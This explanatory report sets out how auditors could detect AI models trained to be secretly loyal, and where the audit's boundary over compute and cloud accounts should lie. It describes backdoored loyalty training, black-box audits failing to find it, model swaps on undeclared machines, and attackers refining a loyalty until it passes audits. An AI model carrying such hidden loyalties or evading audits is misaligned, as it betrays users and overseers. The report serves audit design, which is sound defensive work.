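# Defining the audit boundary around an AI developer's compute, clusters and cloud accounts

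## Why does an audit of a model's training depend on which computers it covers?

The audit boundary around an AI developer is the stated line between the machines, accounts and legal entities that an audit covers and those it leaves out. It matters because every change to an AI model happens on some computer. An auditor checking how a developer made a model works from a list of computers, and a training run on a machine missing from that list may not appear in any of the records the auditor checks.

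A modern AI model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, explains that training adjusts these strengths, called weights, when the model makes mistakes. In practice, the weights are a very large file of numbers. Anyone with a copy can run or alter the model. Developers save copies during training, called checkpoints.

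Building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the same report. Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a comparatively small set of examples, costs far less. Developers routinely fine-tune models to make them more polite, better at writing code or quicker to refuse dangerous requests, and the same procedure can be used to make a model favour one politician.

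Training runs on AI chips, processors that do many multiplications in parallel. Nvidia's H100 is a common standard for comparison, though newer chips outperform it. Compute is the general word for this processing capacity, and it is measured in chips, chip-hours (one chip working for one hour) or arithmetic operations. A cluster is a group of chips networked to work on one job. Developers own some clusters and rent others from cloud companies, which manage each customer's access rights and bills through a cloud account. One developer may hold many cloud accounts.

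The hidden behaviour here is a secret loyalty. The 2026 position paper *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* defines a secretly loyal model as one whose outputs or actions advance the interests of a specific actor, the principal, without disclosure to operators, auditors or users. The principal might be a state, a company or an executive. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) imagine a coding assistant in 2028 that plants subtle security bugs only when it detects signs of American software, and rarely enough that the bugs pass as ordinary mistakes. They think the most ambitious version, a model that schemes for its principal in every situation, was not yet possible when they wrote but may be soon. Researchers have already built narrower versions.

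Customers, competitors and regulators can't object to a model's secret loyalty until someone finds it. An auditor can test the finished model, or can use code, logs, training data and records of computer use to reconstruct how the developer made it, which is called a process audit. A process audit is slow and intrusive, and it would not be worth doing if tests of the finished model were good enough.

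### What tests of the finished model can find

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained models to be secretly loyal to a particular politician, then tried to detect the loyalty. They started from Qwen-2.5-Instruct, an openly available chat model, at three sizes: 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters (roughly, weights). They fine-tuned each one on 60,237 synthetic conversations. In some, a user with extreme views wanted to take drastic action that would help the politician, and the model encouraged it. In the others, the user wasn't extreme or the politician was different, and the model refused. These counterexamples kept the behaviour narrow. In new conversations with both an extreme user and the chosen politician, all three models showed the loyalty about 70% of the time. With a different politician, they showed it at most once in 100 conversations.

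Lamerton and Roger then played the auditor, using black-box methods, which work only with what goes into a model and what comes out. Five of the methods relied on hand-written prompts:

- asking the model outright about its loyalty;
- writing the first words of a confession and letting the model continue;
- doing the same inside a pretend private notepad;
- dropping the chat format, so that the model simply continues a text;
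- letting the model write both sides of a conversation.

Each method got 30 answers from each model at each of five levels of auditor knowledge. Petri, an automated auditing agent, also held 20 longer conversations with each model at each level.

The auditor's prior knowledge made more difference than the choice of method. At level 1 the auditor knew only that models can have hidden objectives. Level 2 added that some have secret loyalties, and level 3 added the kind of conversation that triggered this one. Level 4 gave the politician's name instead of the kind of conversation, and level 5 gave everything. The five prompting methods found nothing on any model at levels 1 to 3. At level 4 the best result was 17%, from questioning the 7-billion-parameter model directly, and eight of the 15 combinations of model and method scored zero. Petri could not reliably tell trained models from untrained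 ones at these levels either. Even at level 5 the results were unclear, because Petri drew out the loyal behaviour in 40 to 50% of its conversations with the trained models, but the untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model gave loyal-looking answers in 70%.

The samples are small, so thirty answers without a hit are compatible with a true rate of around one in ten. The experiment also covered only one type of loyalty, in models that are modest by the standards of late 2026. On the other hand, a real auditor would seldom start out knowing the principal's name.

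Looking at the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger made three more versions of the 7-billion-parameter model, diluting the poisoned conversations (the ones that instil the loyalty) with ordinary chat until they made up 12.5%, 6.25% or 3.125% of the data. They drew 100 conversations at random from each mixture and had another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rate from 1 to 5 how concerning each one looked as training material. The instructions contained no hint about loyalties or politicians. Five of the seven conversations that scored a 5 in the strongest mixture were poisoned, as were three of five in the middle one and one of three in the weakest. These counts are tiny, and the top rating probably missed more than half of the poisoned conversations in the strongest mixture, since a random hundred should contain about a dozen. But Lamerton and Roger point out that one flagged conversation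 is enough to start an investigation.

A monitor can rate only the files the auditor receives, which would not include those from an undisclosed run. Even when the auditor has the files, the monitor may miss carefully made data. Banerjee and Aarne cite an attack called Phantom Transfer, in which a model acting as judge fails to filter out the poisoned examples even when its instructions describe the attack exactly.

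Other testers have had more success with finished models. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, including a secret geopolitical loyalty, and had an AI investigator examine each one. With ten guesses per run, the investigator identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs using ordinary chat and 58.0% using the best additional tool, in which a second model wrote varied texts for the target to continue. Success depended heavily on how the model had learned the behaviour. With the best tool, the success rate exceeded 80% on models that had learned it from documents describing it, but the tool helped much less with models that had learned it from example conversations. An auditor who has only the finished model does not know which kind of training it received.

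Some newer methods read the model's internal activity or retrain the model a little. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) describes a method that takes a public model assumed to be clean, trains it to reproduce the suspect model's internal activity on ordinary prompts, and looks for prompts on which the two models still differ. On a range of planted backdoors, the method ranked prompts related to the trigger well above chance, without any guess about the hidden behaviour. It requires access to the suspect model's internals, a trustworthy reference model, and test prompts that come somewhere near the trigger. The paper's pool of test prompts included a few groups of such prompts that the researchers had specified by hand.

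Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, test a model for a suspected behaviour by training a small share of its adjustable parameters on blatant examples. A model that already has the behaviour learns it more readily. They tried this on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model that sometimes pretends to have run code. Training 5% of the adjustable parameters produced 64% of the full effect for that behaviour, but none for two behaviours that an extensive search had not found in the model. The auditor doesn't need the behaviour's trigger but must already suspect the behaviour, and Kane and colleagues have not yet compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

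Lie detection has a similar limit, because somebody still has to ask the question that provokes the lie. *Telling FIBS* (2026) tested one such detector on eight models with hidden goals. The detector gave a lie a higher score than an honest answer about 94% of the time (the median across the models). Asking the models whether they had answered truthfully did nearly as well, at 91%.

An auditor with access to the weights should use these methods, but they produce much less evidence about what a developer did than about what its model does. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that turns out to be easy to misuse. Checks on the public product will not settle whether somebody fine-tuned its safeguards away or the safeguards were always too weak. Similarly, if a model favours one politician, the cause could be an accident of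 the training data or somebody's deliberate work. The auditor needs the training history to tell these causes apart.

### Books that balance around a missing run

The central technique of a process audit is reconciliation, which comes from accountancy and means matching two independent records of the same thing and explaining every difference. For chips, this takes the form of compute accounting, in which the auditor adds up the known uses of a set of chips and compares the total with what the chips could have done in that time. Baker and colleagues explain that chips suit this method better than the other ingredients of AI because high-end AI chips are specialised and hard to overlook in the quantities that large training runs need. Data and algorithms take up very little physical space, and electricity has too many other uses.

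The table below shows one month at an invented developer. Capacity is the number of chips multiplied by the 720 hours in 30 days, and the auditor takes it from the data-centre operators' records. The next three columns come from the developer's job logs.

| | Chips | Capacity (chip-hours) | Training | Serving users | Idle or in repair | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster A | 1,000 | 720,000 | 610,000 | 70,000 | 40,000 | 0 |
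| Cluster B | 500 | 360,000 | 120,000 | 215,000 | 25,000 | 0 |
| Declared cloud account | 100 | 72,000 | 50,000 | 12,000 | 10,000 | 0 |
| Total | 1,600 | 1,152,000 | 780,000 | 297,000 | 75,000 | 0 |

Every chip-hour in the table has an explanation. Now suppose that in the same month an intruder, an engineer or the chief executive copied a checkpoint from Cluster A to a second cloud account that is not on the auditor's list, fine-tuned it there on 16 chips for five hours, and replaced the original weights with the altered ones. The run took 80 chip-hours, but the table doesn't change because the run used none of the machines in it. The auditor could recount the chips and check the logs again, and the totals would still balance.

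Banerjee and Aarne call this kind of substitution a model swap. The defence they find most promising is for the developer to sign each checkpoint of the weights and verify its origin at every stage of development. Compute accounting on the declared machines would not catch the swap.

*Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) borrows the terms "correctness" and "completeness" from arms control, and both apply here. Correctness means that the identified chips are being used as declared. Completeness means that the inspector has accounted for every chip that could train a model. The hypothetical audit establishes correctness for 1,600 chips but provides no evidence about completeness.

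Better technology for checking what the covered computers did does not show whether the audit covers all of the developer's computers. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing AI chips in tamper-proof enclosures and adding a processor that can sign statements about how the chips have worked. With these devices, a developer could prove that it had never trained a model above some limit on "a particular set" of chips. That would be far stronger evidence than a job log, but it would cover only the chips in that set, and the proof would still be valid if the developer had another thousand chips elsewhere.

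Baker and colleagues build the same distinction into a scheme for verifying agreements between states. Each party declares its large clusters and what it did with them, and an inspector checks whether the party really did what it declared and whether that complied with the rules. The inspector must also rule out undeclared uses, which has two subgoals. Subgoal 2.A is to verify that nobody made undeclared use of the declared clusters. Subgoal 2.B is to verify that there are no undeclared clusters, whether they stand alone or sit inside a data centre the inspector already knows about.

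The two subgoals need different evidence. Compute accounting works well for 2.A. If the logs for Cluster A had accounted for only 700,000 of its 720,000 chip-hours, the other 20,000 would have appeared in the last column and the auditor could have asked about them. No column covers 2.B, so the auditor has to turn to people and records outside the developer's books, such as chip suppliers, or to physical traces.

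Baker and colleagues add that a verification scheme is only about as strong as its weakest subgoal, because a party with something to hide will choose the violation least likely to be detected. If an AI developer had to give stricter accounts of its declared clusters, with no matching effort to find undeclared ones, the main effect would be that a careful cheater trains its model on undeclared clusters instead.

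### How small the missing run can be

A rule of thumb puts the cost of training at about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Ten million tokens is a reasonable size for a run that instils one hidden behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues used 6,000 example conversations per behaviour on a model with 70 billion parameters, which at an assumed 1,500 tokens each comes to nine million. For a model that uses 32 billion parameters on each token, the sum is:

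6 × 32 billion × 10 million ≈ 1.9 × 10¹⁸ operations

Parshall uses a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second for an H100, but real jobs run slower. At 400 trillion, or about 40% of the peak, one chip would need about 80 minutes. Lamerton and Roger's training set had ten times as many conversations, so training on it would take the same chip about half a day.

A training job can need more chips for memory than for arithmetic. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory. At two bytes per parameter, 32 billion parameters take up 64 gigabytes before the training process has any working space, and many recent models store far more parameters than they use on any one token. Just holding the weights may therefore take several chips, even for a job that finishes within an hour.

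Baker and colleagues were concerned with much larger activities. They set their threshold at thousands of high-end chips working for several months, partly so that inspectors would not have to intrude on small users. They write that their methods could verify a rule about 90% of a frontier model's training data, but not necessarily a rule about 100% of it, because a developer could break the stricter rule with very little computing. The examples that instil a secret loyalty would fit easily into the remaining 10%. An auditor looking for a secret loyalty can adopt both subgoals for undeclared use, but not the threshold, because the audit boundary has to include a single rented server as well as a data centre.

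## What counts as compute a developer can reach?

A rented server belongs to the company that rents it out, so an audit boundary that includes it can't follow legal title. Accountants, carbon reporters and legislators have all had to decide where a company ends, and their answers suggest ways to decide whether a machine belongs inside the audit of an AI developer. Here are five candidate tests, with a short name for each:

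- Ownership: the developer holds legal title to the machine.
- Consolidation: the machine belongs to the developer, or to an entity whose accounts the developer must combine with its own.
- Operational control: the developer or one of its subsidiaries has full authority to set the operating policies for the machine.
- Reach: the developer, or someone acting through it, could run a job of their choice on the machine.
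- Weights: a copy of the model's weights sits on the machine, or in storage from which the machine can load it.

Reachable compute is all compute that passes the reach test, whoever owns it. Off-book compute is reachable compute missing from the inventory the developer gives the auditor.

### Rules from accounting, carbon reporting and law

Ownership is easy to check, because invoices and asset registers record it, but it leaves out everything a developer rents or leases.

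Consolidation goes further by combining a parent company's figures with those of the companies it controls, and control usually means holding most of the votes. This test works badly for special-purpose vehicles, which are separate legal entities created to hold particular assets or debts. Contracts settle most of what they do, so their shareholders may have little to vote on. American accounting rules therefore add a test for "variable interest entities", a category that includes entities with too little equity to finance themselves. A company must consolidate one of these if it has the power to direct the activities that most affect the entity's economic performance and stands to bear losses or receive benefits that could be significant to the entity. The international standard, IFRS 10, requires power over the entity, exposure to variable returns from it, and the ability to use that power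 to affect those returns.

These rules exist to show investors who gains and who loses, but a fine-tuning run can cost far too little to matter to them. At an assumed $3 per chip-hour, the 80 chip-hours in the hypothetical developer's second cloud account would cost $240.

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), a law on frontier AI, uses a broader idea of control. It defines a company's affiliates as anyone who controls the company, anyone the company controls, and anyone "under common control" with it, whether directly or through intermediaries. Consolidated accounts cover a parent and the companies it controls, whereas "common control" also includes sister companies. If an AI developer's owner wanted a model that secretly served the owner, a sister company could supply the computers, and the developer's own accounts would not include that company.

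The act's definitions, though, use the affiliate wording only to add up revenue. A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together took in more than $500 million in the previous year. The definition of a frontier developer covers a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of" a model that used more than 10²⁶ operations, and it doesn't mention affiliates. The operation count includes later fine-tuning, but only the changes that "the developer applies". An auditor could borrow the affiliate wording, but would have to apply it to computers instead of revenue.

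Companies that report greenhouse gas emissions also have to decide which power stations and lorries to count as theirs. The Greenhouse Gas Protocol's *Corporate Standard*, the most widely used rulebook, gives them three ways to draw the boundary. Under equity share, a company counts emissions in proportion to its ownership. Under financial control, it counts operations whose financial and operating policies it can direct for its own economic benefit. Under operational control, it counts operations where it or a subsidiary has full authority to introduce and carry out operating policies.

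Equity share doesn't work as a boundary for training runs, because an audit has to cover all of a hidden run even if the developer owns only 40% of the data centre. Operational control works better, but it wrongly assigns rented cloud chips to the cloud company, which manages maintenance, staffing and physical security, even though the tenant decides what the chips compute.

No accounting or carbon standard uses the reach test. The nearest published rule is in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025), which covers how to count the compute behind a model when a legal duty depends on the total. The paper defines the developer as the entity undertaking the process of creating the model, and lets one developer "encompass multiple legal entities in formal partnership". Otherwise two firms could each do half the training and both stay below the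 threshold. The paper also lets developers leave out the compute behind free, openly available resources, so partners might publish a half-trained model and then "download" it from each other. If the partners count as one developer, a regulator can refuse to treat the half-trained model as somebody else's work.

Casper and colleagues' rule counts all compute a developer incurs through its "activities, purchases, and partnerships", so it covers rented chips and outsourced work. It is still too narrow for finding a secret loyalty, partly because it only counts formal partnerships, which leaves out an engineer with a private account. The rule also exempts work done only to reduce risks to society, such as fine-tuning a model to refuse criminal requests, because Casper and colleagues don't want regulation to discourage it. That exemption is reasonable for measuring how much compute went into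 a model. In a process audit, however, it would exclude small runs late in development that train on example conversations, and a run that instils a loyalty could look the same. Lamerton and Roger's loyalty training set contained many refusals. Casper and colleagues do want developers to justify each exemption in a way an auditor can check.

The weights test depends on where the model's weights are held, whichever company holds them. SB 53 imposes a related duty on large frontier developers, who must publish how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. But the act does not count giving a model to a third party mainly to develop or evaluate it as deployment, so a partner lab could hold a copy for months before the developer had to publish the transparency report required at release.

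### Seven hard cases

The table applies the tests to seven arrangements. "Yes" means that the test would put the machines inside the audit boundary.

| Machines | Ownership | Consolidation | Operational control | Reach | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips that a special-purpose vehicle owns and leases to the developer | No | Depends on the contracts | Yes, if the developer sets the operating policies | Yes | Once a copy is there |
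| A cluster rented from a rival | No | No | No | Yes | Once a copy is there |
| A cluster owned by a subsidiary with its own budget | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Once a copy is there |
| The cluster of a partner lab that holds the weights | No | No | No | Only if the agreement gives access | Yes |
| A customer's own servers, running a custom model | No | No | No | Rarely | Yes |
| An employee's personal cloud account | No | No | No | Yes, if the employee can get at the weights | Once a copy is there |
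| Cloud machines that an AI agent could rent | No | No | No | Yes, up to its spending limit | Once a copy is there |

The ownership test fails in every row. It fails even for the subsidiary, because the parent company owns shares in the subsidiary and the subsidiary owns the machines. An auditor could fix this by reading "the developer" as the whole corporate group, but that would amount to applying the consolidation test.

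Whether a developer has to consolidate a special-purpose vehicle depends on the contracts. The developer can lease every chip the vehicle owns without consolidating the vehicle if outside investors take the gains and losses on the chips and someone other than the developer decides when to sell or re-lease them. Lease accounting helps the auditor a little, because a company that leases identified equipment for more than a year normally records its right to use the equipment as an asset once the lease begins. But it records no such asset for an ordinary cloud service, in which the provider chooses the machines.

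When a developer rents a cluster from a rival, the audit boundary should include the capacity allotted to the developer and the accounts that control it. The rest of the rival's data centre is outside the boundary unless it qualifies under another test. The auditor therefore needs the rival's records of the capacity it allotted, but has no reason to ask what the rival trained for itself.

An audit can miss a subsidiary's machines even though the subsidiary passes three tests. The parent's central list of clusters may leave out anything the subsidiary bought from its own budget, and the consolidated financial statements show the spending only as part of a large total. The auditor therefore has to ask each subsidiary for its own list of cloud accounts.

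The reach test is weakest for partners and customers. A partner lab with a copy of the weights can fine-tune the model without the developer running a job. This could affect the model the public uses only if the altered copy can come back to the developer. If the partner returns a checkpoint that the developer then releases, the partner's cluster is part of the model's training history. If a customer's custom model never leaves the customer's servers, work on those servers can't alter the public model, although the customer may want a separate audit of the custom one. When customers order fine-tuning through the developer's own service, the work happens on machines the boundary already covers.

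It is unclear whether "someone acting through it" covers an employee's personal account. If the phrase covers any employee who could rent compute with a payment card, the audit would intrude on the private lives of thousands of people who could never access the weights. A narrower reading covers only staff whose position lets them copy the weights out or put a checkpoint into release. The auditor could list those people and their permissions without listing the compute they rent personally.

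An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks over many steps with tools such as a web browser or a command line. An agent that can open cloud accounts can reach machines that nobody has rented yet, so the inventory can't list them. It can list the agent's authority to buy, including its credentials, means of payment and spending limit, and the dates on which each applied. At $3 per chip-hour, a $5,000 limit would pay for about 1,670 chip-hours, more than 20 times as many as in the invented run.

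An audit for secret loyalties needs to cover both the compute a developer can reach and the compute that holds its model weights. The first category includes rented clusters, leased chips and compute bought by agents. The second adds compute at partner labs and customers that hold the weights.

### Anthropic's compute in late 2026

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, sold shares to the public in November 2026. Its registration statement, a Form S-1, describes a leading developer's compute in unusual detail. Anthropic filed it with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October and amended it on 2, 10 and 17 November. Anthropic (2026) announced that the offering had closed on 20 November.

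The 10 November amendment lists $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). The table below shows the largest named arrangements. The cloud minimums come from the 2 November amendment, as reported in Sean's *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (2026). The other two rows come from the October filing. Zinner's *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (2026) describes the terms with SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI subsidiary, and Rijo's *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (2026) gives the figure for Broadcom, a chip company.

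| Supplier | Commitment | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033; a further $125–150 billion of Google's TPU chips for 2028–2031 is outside the obligations table |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033; Anthropic can cancel capacity that Microsoft fails to deliver |
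| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029; either side can leave on 90 days' notice after initial periods that end in early 2027 |
| Broadcom | $161.2 billion | Equipment leases |

A test based on ownership would miss nearly all of this compute. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment of every kind in the first half of 2026, compared with $8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure. By the end of June, Anthropic had also signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started. There may also be several contracts between a developer and the owner of the chips it uses. Sean points out that Microsoft itself rents some of its capacity from third parties.

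Consolidation does somewhat better because it would include the Anthropic subsidiary that leases equipment from Broadcom. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes this arrangement from the contracts attached to Anthropic's IPO filing. The subsidiary can pay Broadcom's quarterly fees with up to $42 billion of notes instead of cash, so an auditor who looked for the chips in records of cash payments could miss them. Anthropic also filed a list of subsidiaries, which is a sensible place to start finding out who holds which accounts.

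It is harder to decide whether to count compute owned by a special-purpose vehicle. In June 2026 the newsletter Augment Pulse described a deal of roughly $36 billion in which a vehicle would buy TPUs and lease them to Anthropic for data centres in four states. The reports it drew on said that the parties meant to keep the deal off the balance sheet and that nobody had yet publicly confirmed it had closed. Under such a deal, Anthropic could use all of the chips' capacity for its own jobs while the vehicle stayed outside Anthropic's consolidated accounts.

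The big cloud companies invest in Anthropic, but that doesn't make them affiliates. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) explain in *Adding it Up* that Amazon and Google hold non-voting shares, with ownership capped at 12% and 14.99%. The filing defines its main holders and related persons by voting shares, so its sections on related parties leave out the largest relationships.

It is also debatable who controls Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company organised by the co-founders has 50.1% of the votes on matters put to shareholders generally. A separate trust can elect the directors who will make up a majority of the board. An auditor using the affiliate wording would have to decide whether the company, the trust or both control Anthropic before looking for sister companies.

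It is unclear who has operational control of Anthropic's own data-centre programme, Anthropic Direct. Anthropic leases chips directly and houses them in dedicated facilities that other companies operate on its behalf. Global Data Center Hub reports that the first facility opened in 2026 and that a filing names Fluidstack as providing development and operations services. Whether Anthropic or Fluidstack has full authority over operating policy there depends on contract terms that have little to do with who can start a training job.

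The reach test puts all these arrangements inside the audit boundary as soon as the machines are available to Anthropic. A narrower boundary is hard to defend because Anthropic has a "proprietary orchestration layer" that decides which work runs on which chips across the different clouds (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). According to the prospectus, as quoted by Rijo, Anthropic manages its compute "as a single, fungible pool". If an audit covered the Google capacity but not the Amazon capacity, routine scheduling could move a job outside the boundary without anyone trying to hide it.

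The pool contains four families of chips: Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPUs, and graphics processors from Nvidia and AMD. An hour on one isn't equivalent to an hour on another, so an auditor can't add up chip-hours as in the invented developer's table. The auditor has to either tally each family separately or convert all the chip-hours into arithmetic operations.

The weights test may add machines that the scheduling software doesn't manage. Anthropic, for example, sells Claude through all three big cloud platforms. Wherever a cloud company serves Claude from its own chips, those chips hold a copy of the weights, even if Anthropic couldn't schedule a training job there.

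Most of the $900.9 billion headline total pays for future capacity, so it is a poor guide to what Anthropic could reach at any one time. Only $70.7 billion falls due in the year after 30 September 2026. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) puts the third quarter's compute and infrastructure expense at $9.9 billion, which is a better guide to what was running. About half of that, $5.0 billion, was for short-term compute from a provider that the filing does not name. SpaceX reported almost the same amount from an unnamed customer, and Bloomberg reported that the customer was Anthropic, but neither company's filing confirms the match. The auditor's inventory must identify the provider, even though a public filing can leave it unnamed.

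The compute a developer can reach also changes from month to month. Conditions or termination rights apply to about $213.8 billion of Anthropic's commitments. Zinner expects spending with SpaceXAI to reach about $3.1 billion a month on full delivery, due in December 2026. Yet either side could have left the first agreement by early April 2027. The inventory for a model trained over that winter would need start and end dates for each block of capacity. An auditor who had only the list from the day of the audit could miss a cluster that the developer had already given back.

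### Where a wide boundary has to stop

The main argument for a wide boundary is that leaving out a relevant cloud account does more harm than including a harmless one. A harmless account only takes the developer a line in a file and the auditor some time. Omitting one relevant account can hide the whole run, and the managers who negotiate the audit will know where its boundary lies.

But the reach test, taken literally, sets no limit on what an audit must cover. Any developer could sign up with any cloud company tomorrow, so much of the world's commercial computing capacity is within its reach. The test could also extend to suppliers' own suppliers, to compute that employees could rent with their bank cards, and to thousands of customers who may hold custom models. No auditor could inspect all of that, and a report that claimed to cover it would be worthless. A wide boundary also intrudes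 on people who never agreed to an audit, including employees with private accounts and rivals with commercial secrets.

An auditor could rank outside entities by what they receive from the developer, and look hardest at those that receive weights, staff or money. Weights come first because an off-book run can't fine-tune an existing model without a copy of them, and can't affect the released model unless an altered copy comes back. An entity that receives weights and can return them therefore belongs in the full inventory, along with its accounts, capacity and jobs on the model. If an entity receives weights but has no way to return them, the auditor can just record what it holds and check that nothing comes back.

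Staff come next, since a secret run needs people who know the model and its training code. Auditors should ask which accounts seconded engineers, contractors and a founder's other companies can use. Money is the easiest flow to check. Casper and colleagues observe that when a developer buys services from an outside provider, the amount of computing may be unknown but the cost is "unambiguous and auditable". A payment raises an entity's rank only if it could have bought computing, so an expense claim for cloud rental counts but a catering bill does not.

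For Anthropic, this ranking would put Google, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceXAI in the full inventory wherever their machines hold its weights, along with the chips in the Anthropic Direct facilities. A cloud company that Anthropic has never paid, that employs none of its people and that holds none of its weights would be outside, even though Anthropic could open an account there at any time. The company would move up the ranking as soon as Anthropic paid it or copied weights to its machines.

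In carbon reporting, the Greenhouse Gas Protocol distinguishes a company's direct emissions from those of the energy it buys and those of the rest of its supply chain, where estimates are common. An audit boundary could likewise allow different standards of evidence at different distances from the developer, as long as the auditor stated which standard applied to whom. The itemised reports that Casper and colleagues recommend would suit this, because every exclusion would need a written reason that someone could later challenge.

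One weak point in the ranking is that a loyalty can enter through training data prepared elsewhere, without any weights leaving the developer. Casper and colleagues discuss a related accounting problem in DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model. Its reported direct cost of under $6 million left out the cost of training another model that was used to train it. An auditor may want to know which machines produced the outside data, but can also inspect the data itself, because it had to be on the declared machines for training.

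The other, more serious weak point is that a principal with its own chips, such as a state or a wealthy investor, could supply the computing for free. The developer would send no payment and might send no staff, so on two of the three flows this principal would look like a company unconnected to the model. Only the movement of the weights would distinguish it, and whoever copied them would have a strong reason to keep that movement out of the records.

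## Where could an undisclosed fine-tuning run take place?

Chips are the easiest part of a secret run to obtain. The missing run at the invented developer needed only 16 of them for five hours. Whoever ordered it would also need a copy of the weights, a file of training examples, a way to pay, someone able to run the training code and a way to get the altered weights into the release. The location of a run affects how weights, data, money and people have to move, and which organisations hold records of those movements.

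Someone trying to get a model past an audit would probably need more than one attempt. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?*, an essay on hidden goals in AI models, notes that an attacker who knows the auditors' techniques can keep refining how they insert a secret loyalty until the model passes. At 80 chip-hours each, 200 attempts would take 16,000 chip-hours and cost $48,000 at the assumed price of $3 per chip-hour. That is a small expense for a large developer, but it would still appear on someone's bill.

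Court cases and company reports contain precedents for most of the locations below. The precedents involve cryptocurrency, diverted servers and misbehaving AI agents, and none involved training a model to be loyal to anyone. They include only incidents that somebody discovered, so they are weak evidence of how often such incidents happen.

### An off-book cluster

A developer that wanted a whole cluster outside the audit would have to buy or lease the chips, find a building with enough power, connect it and staff it. Dozens of people would know that the cluster existed, though perhaps only two or three would know about the run. Outsiders would hold many of the records, such as the chip supplier's invoices, the landlord's lease and the power company's meter readings. An auditor would have reason to investigate if the developer had received more chips than its register lists, or paid rent on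 a building with no declared cluster.

A couple of unregistered servers inside a declared data centre would be enough for a small run. AI servers commonly hold eight chips, so the invented run needs two servers, and Cluster A has 125. The weights and data may already be on the site's network, so nothing would have to leave the building, and only one engineer and one technician might know about the run. The site would still have delivery notes, entry logs, network addresses and repair tickets. If the developer rents the space, the building's operator holds some of these. Retired and spare machines deserve particular attention because a server may come off the register on the day the accountants write it off, even if it still works.

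Staff have hidden machines on an employer's premises before. Cluley (2025), in *Wind farm worker sentenced after turning turbines into a secret crypto mine*, describes a technical manager at a Dutch wind-farm operator who secretly installed cryptocurrency mining rigs at two of its sites. The rigs, computers that run continuously to earn digital coins, drew power from the company's own turbines. A complete list of the company's sites would not have revealed them.

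### Rented cloud capacity

Renting compute takes fewer people than building it, and one engineer with a payment card can do it. But the weights have to reach the rented machines, and for a large model the transfer is conspicuous. A trillion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter takes up two terabytes, and sending it over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes about four and a half hours.

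The cloud company records the customer's name, payment method and the hours each machine ran, but it usually doesn't know what the machines computed. Detailed activity logs often expire after some months unless the customer arranges to keep them, while invoices last for years. An auditor who arrives long after a model's release may therefore be able to establish that somebody rented chips, but not what they trained.

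The U.S. Department of Justice's *Crypto Influencer Sentenced to Prison for Multi-Million Dollar "Cryptojacking" Scheme* shows how much computing one person can obtain. Charles O. Parks III defrauded two well-known cloud companies out of more than $3.5 million of computing, which he used to mine nearly $1 million of cryptocurrency. At $3 per chip-hour, $3.5 million would buy about 1.17 million chip-hours, slightly more than the invented developer's whole capacity for a month. Parks's suppliers had a reason to investigate because they lost money, but a cloud company would not have that reason to investigate a principal who pays on time.

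An unauthorized person can also use an account that is on the inventory. Joshua Paul Armbrust resigned from Digital River, an e-commerce company, in February 2020. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Minnesota Man Pleads Guilty in "Cryptojacking" Scheme* (2025), he repeatedly entered its Amazon cloud account between December 2020 and May 2021 and mined Ethereum, a cryptocurrency, on the rented machines. This cost Digital River more than $45,000, enough to pay for about 187 runs of the size in the invented example. Compute accounting could catch this kind of misuse.

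Armbrust's proceeds, a little over $7,000, went from a digital wallet to accounts at the Coinbase exchange and then to his bank. A loyalty run leaves no such trail because it produces weights that nobody needs to sell. The auditor therefore has to start from the spending. Leads worth following up include cloud charges in expense claims, accounts registered to company email addresses, former employees whose access still works, and the free credits that cloud companies give to start-ups and researchers, which cover computing without a payment.

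### A subsidiary or an intermediary

A subsidiary can receive weights over the company's network as part of ordinary work, and it may have its own engineers and budget. Its managers and purchasing staff would know about the machines even if head office didn't. The useful records are its ledger, bank statements and local suppliers' invoices, which may be in another country and with a different accounting firm. A subsidiary that spends heavily on computing without a product or research programme to explain it would be an obvious place to look.

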